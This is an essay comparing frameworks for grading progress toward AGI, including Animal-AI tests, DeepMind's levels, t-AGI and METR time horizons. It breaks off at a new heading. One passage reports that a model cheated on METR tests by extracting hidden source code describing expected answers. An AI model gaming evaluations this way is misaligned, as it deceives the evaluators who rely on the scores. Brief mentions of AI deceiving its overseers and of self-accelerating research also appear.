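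LeCun's dishwasher example shows that a system can pass a difficult exam without having easy physical skills. He was comparing machines with a child, so the example is evidence that they fall short of people, but not that they fall short of cats, which can't load a dishwasher either. His answer also abandons the idea of ranking intelligence on a single scale. If a system can pass the bar exam while lacking abilities that every dog has, these abilities can develop separately, and "below a cat" can only mean worse than a cat at particular things.

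The claim that cat-level AI has to come before human-level AI can be read in two ways. The first is almost true by definition. People can find their way around a cluttered room and remember where they left food, so a machine that can do everything people can do must be able to do these things too. The second is a prediction that engineers will have to build a machine with a cat's abilities first, because the human ones depend on them. Evolution offers some support for this, since animals could hunt long before any of them could talk. But machines have already departed from that order, since they passed law exams before they could wash dishes.

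Whether AGI requires the abilities LeCun admires in cats also depends on the definition of AGI. Under OpenAI's charter, it depends on how much physical work "most economically valuable work" includes, because a plumber needs those abilities much more than an accountant working at a screen does.

LeCun still rejects language models as a route to human-level AI. He told an interviewer in May 2025 that we won't get there "by just scaling up LLMs", as quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy, in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, reported him calling LLMs "not a viable path" to it. This is a claim about method. He could be right even if no cat-level machine ever appears as a separate step, and language models could lead to human-level AI while remaining clumsier than cats.

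### Testing machines on animal tasks

Experiments can partly settle whether machines have the abilities that LeCun lists. Psychologists have spent more than a century designing tests for animals, which can't follow spoken instructions, and *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) adapted some of these tests for AI. The software agent is a ball in a simulated square arena 40 times as wide as the ball. It gains points by touching green and yellow spheres and loses points as time passes. Touching a red sphere ends the attempt.

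In the competition that followed, the Animal-AI Olympics, developers knew which objects could appear in the arena but not what the tests would be. The competition had 300 tasks, each with three variants, arranged in ten levels. Level 1 only required the agent to fetch food in an open space. In level 8 the food disappeared behind something and the agent had to find it, which tested object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. In level 10 the agent could reach the food only by using another object as a tool.

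Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 of the competition's agents on 40 of the tasks. The children played at home, in an online game. They earned 61% of the available points on average, while the agents averaged 34% and the best agent, ironbar, got 49%. The comparison favoured the agents by excluding every entry that failed at least half of the level 1 tasks, which removed nearly half of the field, but the children had twice as long for each task to allow for their slower reactions.

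The agents did about as well as the children on the first two levels. On object permanence and four other levels, including tool use, no agent reached the pass mark on average, while at least some children did. Tool use was difficult for the children too. The agents were also much worse at simply going to the food when the walls and floor had an unusual colour, which suggests that they had learned what the usual arena looked like rather than a general way of finding food.

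Later agents didn't necessarily do better. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025) trained Dreamer-v3, a learning program that had set records in Minecraft, on one variant of every task in the competition. The original entrants couldn't do this, yet Dreamer-v3 would have come only 25th out of 64. A program that followed a few handwritten rules would have come 27th, one that moved at random 60th, and PPO, a standard learning algorithm, 61st. However, the competition's winner was a customized version of PPO with nearly three times as much training, so these rankings depend heavily on how each agent was trained.

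*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested three language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on the same 40 tasks, with three attempts at each. At each step the model received a picture of the arena and wrote a short script, for example to turn 90 degrees and go forward ten units. The models completed some tasks without special training, but the children outperformed them.

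Part of that gap may come from the controls. The model received no visual input while its script was running, so it couldn't correct its course if a ball rolled away, whereas a child at a keyboard could. All three models are also from 2024, and their successors are much more capable, so the result is weak evidence about the models of 2026. Researchers are still working on at least one of the abilities involved, object permanence. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (September 2026) concerns models that predict how a scene will change.

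None of these experiments included a cat. Voudouris and colleagues took the task designs from research on animals such as crows, octopuses and goldfish, and they describe the study with children as a stepping stone towards testing animals in the same arena. Until somebody tests cats there, we can compare an agent's score of 49% with children's scores, but we can't say whether the agent is above or below a cat.

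### Why psychologists don't rank species on one line

A cat's low score in the arena would be hard to interpret. Cats are poor at telling red from green, and in Animal-AI a green sphere earns points while a red one ends the attempt. The score might reflect the cat's eyesight, or it might mean that the cat wasn't hungry, or that an animal used to hunting by sound and smell understood little of a silent picture on a screen. Species differ in their senses, motives and habitats, so the same test seldom measures the same thing in two of them.

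This has led psychologists to wrong conclusions about real animals. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes experiments in which a researcher put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, and researchers concluded that dogs couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the container was distracting them. In other tests, dogs appear to have object permanence.

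It is just as easy to overestimate an animal's abilities as to underestimate them. Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from his owner. People can make both mistakes with AI. Language models did badly at sums with large numbers partly because their software splits a number into chunks instead of single digits, and they improved greatly when researchers reduced this problem. Image classifiers seemed to recognize objects as people do, but changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make them fail.

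Better tests alone would not produce a ranking of species. William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell argued in *Scala Naturae: Why There Is No Theory in Comparative Psychology* (1969) that psychologists had been arranging living animals on a ladder from fish to humans, as if each were an earlier stage of the next. Evolution branches, however, and cats are not ancestors of monkeys or people. They have been adapting to their own way of life for as long as humans have to theirs. A sequence from rat to cat to monkey to human is therefore not a history of how human intelligence developed, and it gives engineers no reason to expect that they must reach cat-level intelligence before human-level intelligence.

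Euan Macphail went further in *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982). He proposed that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence, because nobody had ruled out that the apparent differences came from the animals' senses, movements or motivation. The hypothesis is hard to refute, since one can always suggest that a test suited one species better than another, and this is a good reason to be wary of it. If Macphail was right, cat-level AI would be no different from dog-level or goldfish-level AI. He made an exception for people because they have language, which LeCun sets aside when he ranks language models below a cat.

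## DeepMind's levels of human percentiles, November 2023

In November 2023, eight researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for AGI that compares AI systems with people, not animals. Its middle three levels compare them only with people who already have the skill a task requires. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) start from the problem that 100 AI experts would probably give 100 different definitions of AGI. They review nine definitions, derive six principles from them, and sort AI systems into a table by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. They presented a revised version, *Position* (2024), at a machine-learning conference.

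### What nine earlier definitions contributed

| Definition | The DeepMind researchers' assessment |
|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1950: people can't tell the machine's writing from a person's | What a machine can do is a better question than whether it thinks, but the test mostly shows how easy people are to fool |
| John Searle, 1980 ("strong AI"): a program that really has a mind | Impractical, because scientists don't agree on how to detect consciousness |
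| Mark Gubrud, 1997: systems that rival the brain in complexity and speed | Language models succeed without learning as people do, so AGI needn't resemble a brain |
| Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, 2001: a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do | Leaves out physical tasks, but doesn't specify which tasks or which people |
| Murray Shanahan, 2015: AI that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human | Rightly includes the ability to learn |
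| OpenAI, 2018: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Economic value is a possible yardstick, but some abilities have no clear price |
| Gary Marcus, 2022: flexible and general, and as resourceful and reliable as people | Covers both generality and performance, but the five tests he proposes aren't enough |
| Mustafa Suleyman, 2023: AI that can turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months | Rewards complex work in the real world, but profit is a narrow and possibly dangerous goal |
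| Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, 2023: the best language models are already AGI | Generality is crucial, but a system must also do the tasks reliably well |

Marcus's five tests are to understand a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write a bug-free 10,000-line program, and translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Morris and colleagues like the idea of attaching tests to a definition. They think failing some of these might show that a system isn't AGI, but doubt that passing all five would show that it is. Any short list of tests has this problem, because developers who know the list can build a system that does those things and little else.

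The eight researchers, including Legg, object that the definition he popularized doesn't specify "what tasks?" or "which people?". Their levels define the people in fair detail but leave the tasks almost entirely unspecified.

### Six principles

Morris and colleagues conclude that a definition of AGI should follow six principles:

1. Judge what a system can do, not how it does it. An AGI doesn't have to think as people do, be conscious or have feelings.
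2. Measure both generality and performance.
3. Include cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but don't require physical ones.
4. Judge a system's potential, whether or not anyone has put it to work.
5. Use tasks that people value in real life, even if they are harder to score than the usual tests.
6. Define stages along the path to AGI as well as the endpoint.

The third principle leaves physical skill out of the definition of AGI, which excludes much of what Yann LeCun admires in cats. A system could reach the highest level without being able to cross a room. Morris and colleagues accept that a machine may need a body to learn enough about the world for some cognitive tasks, but its physical skill would still only be a means of reaching AGI.

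"Levels of AGI" treats metacognition as essential, and includes in it the ability to learn new skills, to know when to ask for help and to understand what other people know and want. It requires learning because no developer can prepare a system in advance for every use people will find for it. A model that answers exam questions brilliantly but can't learn an unfamiliar job would therefore lack an essential ability.

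The fourth principle addresses a weakness DeepMind's researchers see in economic definitions. A program that is legally barred from practising medicine earns nothing as a doctor, but it might still be able to do the job. Requiring a program to replace human workers before it counts as AGI would make the definition depend on regulators and customers as well as the technology. It would also mean that nobody could identify a dangerous system as AGI until it was in use.

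### Six levels and two columns

The table has six levels of performance and two columns for generality. The narrow column is for systems that do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and the general column is for systems that do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
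| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early program that followed simple rules | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
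| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, the chess program Stockfish | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence (ASI) |

The general examples date from 2023. Morris and colleagues called level 4 "Virtuoso" in the 2023 paper and its June 2024 version. In a later text, they renamed it "Exceptional" but kept the 99th percentile. Both names are still in use, so "Virtuoso AGI" and "Exceptional AGI" refer to the same level.

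DeepMind's table has separate columns for narrow and general systems, which solves the problem of where to place Deep Blue, which ranked just below a monkey on Moravec's hardware line. The table puts Deep Blue at level 4 in the narrow column because it can only play chess. A model can appear in both columns. The table lists the best language models of 2023 at level 1 as general systems and at level 2 in the narrow column for short essays and simple programs.

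A general system at level 5 would do a wide range of tasks better than any human, which would be hard to demonstrate. Morris and colleagues add that it might also do things people can't, such as decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals. Their example of a narrow system at this level is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence more accurately than the world's top scientists.

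Morris and colleagues call the ratings in the table approximate and say that unambiguous ratings will need a standard set of tasks. They did not base any of the ratings on testing a system against a sample of people. Grammarly's place at level 3, for example, is their estimate, not a finding that it corrects grammar better than 90% of skilled proofreaders.

Morris and colleagues use a separate scale for autonomy, which describes how people and an AI system divide work. At level 0, a person does everything. At level 1, the AI is a tool for minor tasks, such as checking grammar. At level 2, it is a consultant that does substantial work when asked, such as summarizing documents. At level 3, it is an equal collaborator, at level 4, an expert that leads the work with human guidance, and at level 5, a fully autonomous agent. Better performance makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people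 can still choose a lower one. For example, a teacher might ban AI from an exam however good it is. This scale resembles the levels of driving automation more closely than the AGI levels do.

### How many tasks are "most" tasks?

A system's level is the minimum standard it reaches on most cognitive tasks. A Competent AGI must at least match the median skilled adult on most of them, although it can be Expert or even Superhuman on a few.

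The paper isn't consistent about what "most" means. Morris and colleagues write that a system can be assigned a level for practical purposes if it passes the majority of a benchmark at that level, which could mean just over half of the tasks. But in the same paragraph, they decline to set a required percentage and expect it to be "very high", though probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

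Suppose a system reaches at least level 1 on 98 of 100 tasks, level 2 on 80, level 3 on 55 and level 4 on 20. It would be an Expert AGI (level 3) if a level required more than half of the tasks, but only an Emerging AGI (level 1) if a level required 90% of them.

According to Morris and colleagues, it is simpler to show that a system has not reached a level, because we only have to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. But a system that has to pass only most tasks can fail a few and still reach the level, unless the tasks it fails are compulsory. Morris and colleagues leave open whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory at certain levels.

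"Levels of AGI" does not specify which tasks to include, and it proposes no benchmark. It suggests that a benchmark should cover language, mathematics, logic, spatial reasoning, social skills, learning and creativity, with some open-ended tasks judged by people. It also recommends a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks. New tasks make it harder for developers to train a system for the test, but they also mean that a system could drop a level without getting any worse. A level would therefore need a date and a benchmark version.

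Another open question is which tools the people in the comparison can use. Morris and colleagues would rather judge a self-driving car's safety against drivers who have modern safety aids than against drivers who have none, because the car would replace drivers who have them. By the same reasoning, as accountants and programmers start to use AI, the median skilled adult gets better at the job, and a system has to improve to stay at level 2.

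### The people each level refers to

The table uses three reference groups: an unskilled human for level 1, adults who have the relevant skill for levels 2 to 4, and everyone for level 5. The skilled group depends on the task. For writing in English, it consists of adults who are literate and fluent in English. For translating Hungarian, it would consist of people who know Hungarian, so a program could not get a high rating by knowing a few hundred words, as it could if it were compared with all adults.

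To convert a percentile of skilled adults into a percentile of all adults, we need to know how many people have the skill. Suppose that 20% of adults have it and that everyone else does worse. A system at the 50th percentile of skilled adults beats the 80% without the skill and half of the remaining 20%:

80 + 0.5 × 20 = 90

The system is therefore at the 90th percentile of all adults. More generally, if a share s of adults have the skill and a system is at percentile p among them, its percentile among all adults is 100 × (1 − s) + s × p.

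| Share of adults with the skill | Competent (50th of skilled) | Expert (90th of skilled) | Exceptional (99th of skilled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 90 | 99 |
| 50% | 75 | 95 | 99.5 |
| 20% | 90 | 98 | 99.8 |
| 1% | 99.5 | 99.9 | 99.99 |

The last three columns show percentiles of all adults. If one adult in a hundred has a skill, a Competent system does better at it than 99.5% of adults. "Better than 90% of people" could therefore mean Expert, Competent or Emerging, depending on how rare the skill is. The calculation is less exact for skills such as drawing, since some people who have never had a lesson draw better than some who have.

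The rule seems sensible for many purposes. Someone who needs a contract translated is choosing between a program and a human translator, and doesn't care that the program beats people who don't know the language. But applying the rule requires deciding who counts as skilled, and Morris and colleagues give little guidance on this beyond their English example.

In chess, that decision can greatly change a program's level. Suppose 500 adults in a town know the rules, 50 of them play for a club, and every club player is better than the other 450. A program that beats all 450 casual players and five of the club players is at the 91st percentile among people who know the rules, which makes it Expert, but at the 10th among club players, which makes it Emerging.

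The boundary between levels 1 and 2 is also awkward. A system that does better than 40% of professional translators is much more than "somewhat better than an unskilled human", but it hasn't reached the 50th percentile of skilled adults, which level 2 requires. Presumably it stays at level 1, because there is no level in between. For tasks that nearly every adult can do, such as following a simple conversation, there are hardly any unskilled adults to compare a system with.

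The change of group at level 5 makes less difference, because adding people who lack a skill doesn't make it harder to beat everyone. But the change also adds children, a few of whom play chess better than almost any adult.

The skilled group changes from task to task, so a Competent AGI has to match the median translator at translation, the median programmer at programming and so on. This means it is not equivalent to any ordinary person. If ten tasks each required a different skill that 20% of adults have, and the skills were independent, only about one adult in 6,800 would reach the skilled median on six or more tasks. Real skills overlap, so the true share would be higher.

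This makes level 2 more demanding than it sounds. Morris and colleagues consider "Competent AGI" the best match for many earlier definitions, including Legg's machine that can do what people can typically do. The two standards are close for everyday tasks but not for specialist ones, because a typical person can't translate Hungarian or write software. DeepMind's later measurement protocol, by Burnell and colleagues, drops the skilled-adults rule.

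### Why DALL-E 2 was rated "Expert"

Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that makes pictures from written descriptions, at level 3 because its images are better than "most people are able to draw". It falls short of level 4 because it makes mistakes such as drawing hands with the wrong number of fingers and writing illegible text.

"Levels of AGI" requires a Level 3, or Expert, system to do better than 90% of skilled adults, not 90% of all adults. If 20% of adults can draw well, a program could draw better than most people without beating any of the skilled ones. To be Expert, it would have to beat 98% of all adults, meaning the 80% who can't draw well and 90% of those who can.

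DALL-E 2 may still have deserved its rating for some kinds of picture. It could produce a convincing oil painting in seconds, which few trained artists can do. But Morris and colleagues cite no comparison with artists, and an illustrator who often got the number of fingers wrong would probably not be in the top 10% of the profession. The example suggests that even Morris and colleagues find their skilled-adults rule difficult to follow. We can easily imagine how well most people draw a horse, but to know how well a 90th-percentile illustrator draws one, we would need to test illustrators.

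Morris and colleagues add that DALL-E 2 may be only Competent in practice, because most users find it hard to write descriptions that produce its best work. Skilled users were even selling their descriptions. This shows a conflict between two of the six principles. DALL-E 2 should keep the rating an expert user can get from it if we judge a system by its potential, but it should get the rating an ordinary user sees if we test it under realistic conditions, as the paper recommends here. The paper doesn't specify which principle should decide a system's level.

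### ChatGPT as an "Emerging AGI"

ChatGPT's rating got the most attention, including a headline in The Decoder, *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google Deepmind*. Morris and colleagues judged that in September 2023 the leading language models, including ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2, were Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple programming, but still Emerging at most others, including mathematics and tasks that required factual accuracy. Because the overall level depends on performance at most tasks, the models were at level 1.

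This was a reasonable judgement of the models of 2023. The conference paper still dated it to September 2023, although the paper came out nine months later, when newer models were available. We can't infer from it where the much more capable models of 2026 belong.

The name "Emerging AGI" can mean either a type of AGI or something that isn't AGI yet. Morris and colleagues consider it an advantage that their scale accommodates different definitions of AGI. The claim by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that language models were already AGI corresponds to level 1, most older definitions to level 2, and OpenAI's charter to level 4. People who disagreed about whether ChatGPT was AGI could therefore agree that it was at level 1.

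They would then still disagree about which level should be called AGI. The scale usefully clarifies this disagreement, but it can't resolve it for a contract or law that refers to "AGI" without specifying a level.

OpenAI's definition is also hard to place. A company might replace an average accountant with an equally good but cheaper program, which would require level 2. Morris and colleagues put OpenAI's standard at level 4, but elsewhere they expect level 3 AI to become a substitute for workers in more and more industries. The charter's phrase "outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans, so any of these readings is possible.

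### Degrees of generality

The table has six levels of performance but only two of generality. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (who also works at DeepMind) call the table a valuable starting point but argue that generality comes in degrees, and that people need to know how general a system is to predict its effects. They propose five levels of generality, plus a level zero, and rate four systems on this scale.

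| Level | What the system can do | Systems they rated |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | None |
| G.1 | Master one specific task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | Master a set of closely related tasks, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Work in several domains that need different abilities, such as language and logic | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Work in the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
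| G.5 | Do every human cognitive task | None |

This separates systems that DeepMind's 2023 table groups together as "narrow". AlphaGo plays one game, while AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi and would presumably be at G.2. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel care about the distinction because a failure in a narrow system usually stays in one area, whereas a general system can cause problems in many at once.

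However, their own scale doesn't distinguish between ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the second was a much stronger model. It also requires systems from G.3 upwards to "operate successfully" but, unlike DeepMind's scale, doesn't define success by a human percentile. A system's level therefore depends on the standard chosen for each task. ChatGPT-3.5 could attempt most kinds of cognitive task in writing, so it would reach G.4 with a low enough standard, but it might not reach G.3 with the standard of a skilled professional.

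Morris and colleagues' definition of generality does include such a standard, since it is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. The definition also allows for degrees, so the invented system with 100 tasks has a generality of 98% at level 1, 80% at level 2, 55% at level 3 and 20% at level 4. The two columns leave out these numbers, but the definition doesn't require that. Morris and colleagues recommend that developers publish each model's mixture of levels in its documentation. Doing so would answer much of the criticism.

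A simpler solution is to add a column, as *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) does by putting "specialized generalists" between narrow and general systems. These are AI systems that are expert in some field and also have broader abilities. The examples are Med-Gemini and MedPrompt, which apply general language models to medicine. DeepMind's table would class such a system as either a narrow Expert, which leaves out its breadth, or an Emerging AGI, which leaves out its expertise. A third column helps with this case, but the boundaries between columns remain just as vague.

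### Levels without a test

A more serious criticism is that there is no test for rating a general system objectively against the levels. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no clear meaning without an agreed set of tasks, an agreed way to combine abilities and a fixed budget of resources. It also objects that humans aren't fully general themselves, since they fail at tasks that are trivial for machines, such as arithmetic with very large numbers.

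The second objection only slightly weakens DeepMind's levels, which require a system to do well on most tasks, not all. The first is harder to answer. The levels define the human comparison group more carefully than the phrase "human-level" does, but they don't specify the tasks, the share of them a system has to pass, or how much time and help it can have. So an AI company and its critics could apply the levels honestly to the same model and disagree about the result.

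Morris and colleagues say they deliberately left out a benchmark because building one would be very complex and they wanted people from other organizations and disciplines to take part. They aimed to clarify what a benchmark should measure. This is a fair defence of a first paper, and a rushed test might have been worse than none, since developers would have trained their models to pass it. But DeepMind did not publish its measurement protocol until March 2026, more than two years later, and Burnell and colleagues still found existing tests insufficient.

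DeepMind wrote the scale and also builds some of the systems in the table, including three of the five narrow examples at levels 4 and 5. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that when a definition's author profits from a particular answer, the definition isn't necessarily wrong but is less suitable as a public standard, like a safety standard written by the company that has to obey it.

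Still, I expect almost anyone's list of the strongest narrow systems would include AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaFold. The table also puts Google's own chatbots at level 1, alongside ChatGPT.

 

DeepMind has used the levels for planning even without a test for them. Morris and colleagues predicted that the most extreme risks, such as an AI deceiving the people in charge of it, would mostly appear at levels 4 and 5. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm, accordingly focuses on "Exceptional AGI (Level 4)", a system that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

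A rough description is enough for researchers to start preparing for a system that outperforms almost every specialist, and the paper argues for preparing before there is clear evidence of dangerous abilities. A rule that required a company to stop training a model, or to bring in outside inspectors, once the model reached level 4 would need a more precise description. The company and the inspectors would first have to agree on which tasks to test, which skilled adults to compare the model with, and what "most" means.

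## Levels named after working time, school grades and organisations, 2023 to 2024

To apply DeepMind's levels, we would need a sample of skilled adults for every task. Four other proposals from 2023 and 2024 use reference points that are easier to picture: how long an expert takes to do a task, whether a system can replace human workers, how far a child has got at school, and what an organisation can do. Only the proposal based on working time has led to regular measurements.

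### Grading by working time

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo grades systems by a length of time, t. His "t-AGI" does better than most experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts can spend only time t on each one.

| Time t | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognize an object in a picture, tell whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text, look up a fact, blur a photograph |
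| 1 hour | Sit an exam, write a short article, diagnose a patient |
| 1 day | Write an insightful essay, review a scientific paper, negotiate a business deal |
| 1 month | Found a startup, write an operating system, make a scientific discovery |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

The time limit applies only to the people. Ngo ignores the AI's running time and computing use because he expects that a system able to do a task at all will usually need little of either.

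He had several reasons to expect long tasks to be harder for AI. Even people struggle to stay on course for months. The longer a language model works, the further its situation gets from those in its training, and training a model on long tasks takes more computing power and more calendar time. The scale stops at a year because longer projects, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, can almost always be split into shorter ones.

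Ngo adds a second number, n, to cover groups as well as individuals. A (t, n)-AGI outperforms any group of n people working together on a task for time t. He typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outperform all of humanity working together for a year. Nobody could run that comparison, but one with a smaller group, such as ten people working for a month, would be feasible.

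In 2023 Ngo judged that the best systems were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. He didn't propose a test. A test for a 1-hour AGI would need a representative set of one-hour tasks, several experts to attempt each one, and judges to compare the results. If "most" in his definition means more than half, the system would have to beat more than half of the experts on more than half of the tasks.

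The physicist Steven Byrnes objected that an expert's quick answer can depend on years of earlier work. For example, Ed Witten can answer in one second string theory questions that were far beyond any AI of the time. Ngo replied that it is unfair to choose questions an expert happens to have studied, and that doing a month of new research is a one-month task, which needs a 1-month AGI.

Byrnes also doubted that tasks that take people the same amount of time are equally hard for AI. He thought a language model might soon summarize a 10,000-page book, which takes a person about a month. But he had once spent a month or two working out how to think about a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers, and he thought AI would need new algorithms to do that. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but he expected the gaps between them to be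 shorter than we would otherwise think. How useful Ngo's scale is depends on whether he is right.

### What METR's time horizons measure

METR's time horizon comes closest to measuring t. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

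METR pays experts to attempt its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on each task several times and fits a curve:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^b)

T is the time a person needs, H is the 50% horizon and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If, for example, H is two hours and b is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

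In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026), so there is little data for finding the point at which such a strong model fails half the time. The human times are also uncertain. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but couldn't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%.

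When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes cheated by exploiting flaws in the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

METR updated its time horizon chart in November 2026, using much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models are weaker at judgement than at coding. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The announcement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also says that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

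### Why a 16-hour horizon isn't a 16-hour AGI

Succeeding half the time is closer to beating most experts than it sounds. METR's time for a task is the average among the experts who succeeded, so roughly half of those experts needed longer. If we stopped every expert at that time, at most about half would have finished, which is no better than the model.

GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, is a borderline case. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. It would therefore beat most experts with that time limit on between a third and two-thirds of these tasks, while Ngo requires more than half.

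The choice of tasks makes a bigger difference. Ngo's condition covers most cognitive tasks, while METR's suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because models perceive images poorly. At that ratio, GPT-5's horizon would fall to between 1.4 and 3.4 minutes. Ngo had thought it more likely than not that by the end of 2025 AI would beat any human at any computer task an office worker can do in ten minutes. This prediction probably failed, because the horizon for operating a computer by sight was well below ten minutes.

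OpenAI's results on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, also support Byrnes's doubt about task length. A job's price was unrelated to whether a model could do it, even though price should be a decent guide to the hours an engineer needs. METR doesn't know why price failed to predict success.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and the experts who attempt them lack background knowledge, like new employees. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data on research tasks inside OpenAI. He finds that models manage far shorter tasks there, and that the length of task they can complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. A company's own tasks are closer than a benchmark to what Ngo had in mind, but they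 are only one kind of work.

Ngo's guess about the rate of progress has been more accurate. In 2023 he suggested that t would grow tenfold every 18 months, or double about every 5.4 months, though he called the estimate "very haphazard". The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Newsroom America reports a doubling time of four months. Another reader of Ngo's post had predicted that growth would accelerate as AI took over parts of AI research.

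### Replacing people, then improving without them

Feng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Are We From AGI*, base their levels on how much work is left for people.

| Level | Main requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Embryonic AGI | Matches or beats people at particular benchmark tasks | GPT-4 |
| 2: Superhuman AGI | Replaces people at real-world tasks, with no human help | Very few systems, in specialized fields such as Go |
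| 3: Ultimate AGI | Improves itself without people once it has a goal, even a vague one | None, and perhaps impossible |

A coding assistant at level 1 suggests code that a person has to check. At level 2 it also writes the tests and supervises the release of the software. At level 3 it takes a general instruction and coordinates several level 2 assistants to carry it out.

Feng and colleagues also provide a checklist of 17 characteristics, of which level 1 requires three, level 2 ten and level 3 all 17. The checklist is less exact than it looks, because it gives no pass marks and doesn't specify which humans a system has to surpass. It also conflicts with the text's description of level 2, which includes creativity and complex decision-making. The checklist reserves both for level 3. The text gives a Go program as an example of level 2, but the checklist requires a level 2 system to generalize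 knowledge across domains, which a Go program can't do.

Level 3 also requires empathy and strong alignment with human values, so a system that could redesign itself without help but didn't care about people would not be an Ultimate AGI. If it ignored its users' preferences, it would also fail the level 2 checklist. This is a serious defect in a scale meant to help researchers approach AGI responsibly, because such a system would be among the most dangerous and its level should reflect what it can do.

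The self-improvement requirement is at least clear enough to test. A system would have to produce a better successor without human intervention, preferably more than once. Researchers currently measure how much AI speeds up the people who build it, which is a weaker requirement. In September, METR (2026) evaluated whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic. One of the five tests was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

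Two months later METR published a heavily redacted study of Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the study found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing research. This is strong evidence that AI contributes to its own development, but it doesn't meet Feng and colleagues' condition. A laboratory could work ten times as fast as before and still depend on people for a few essential decisions. The scale has no level for such a laboratory, although the speed-up would matter enormously.

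### From preschooler to high schooler

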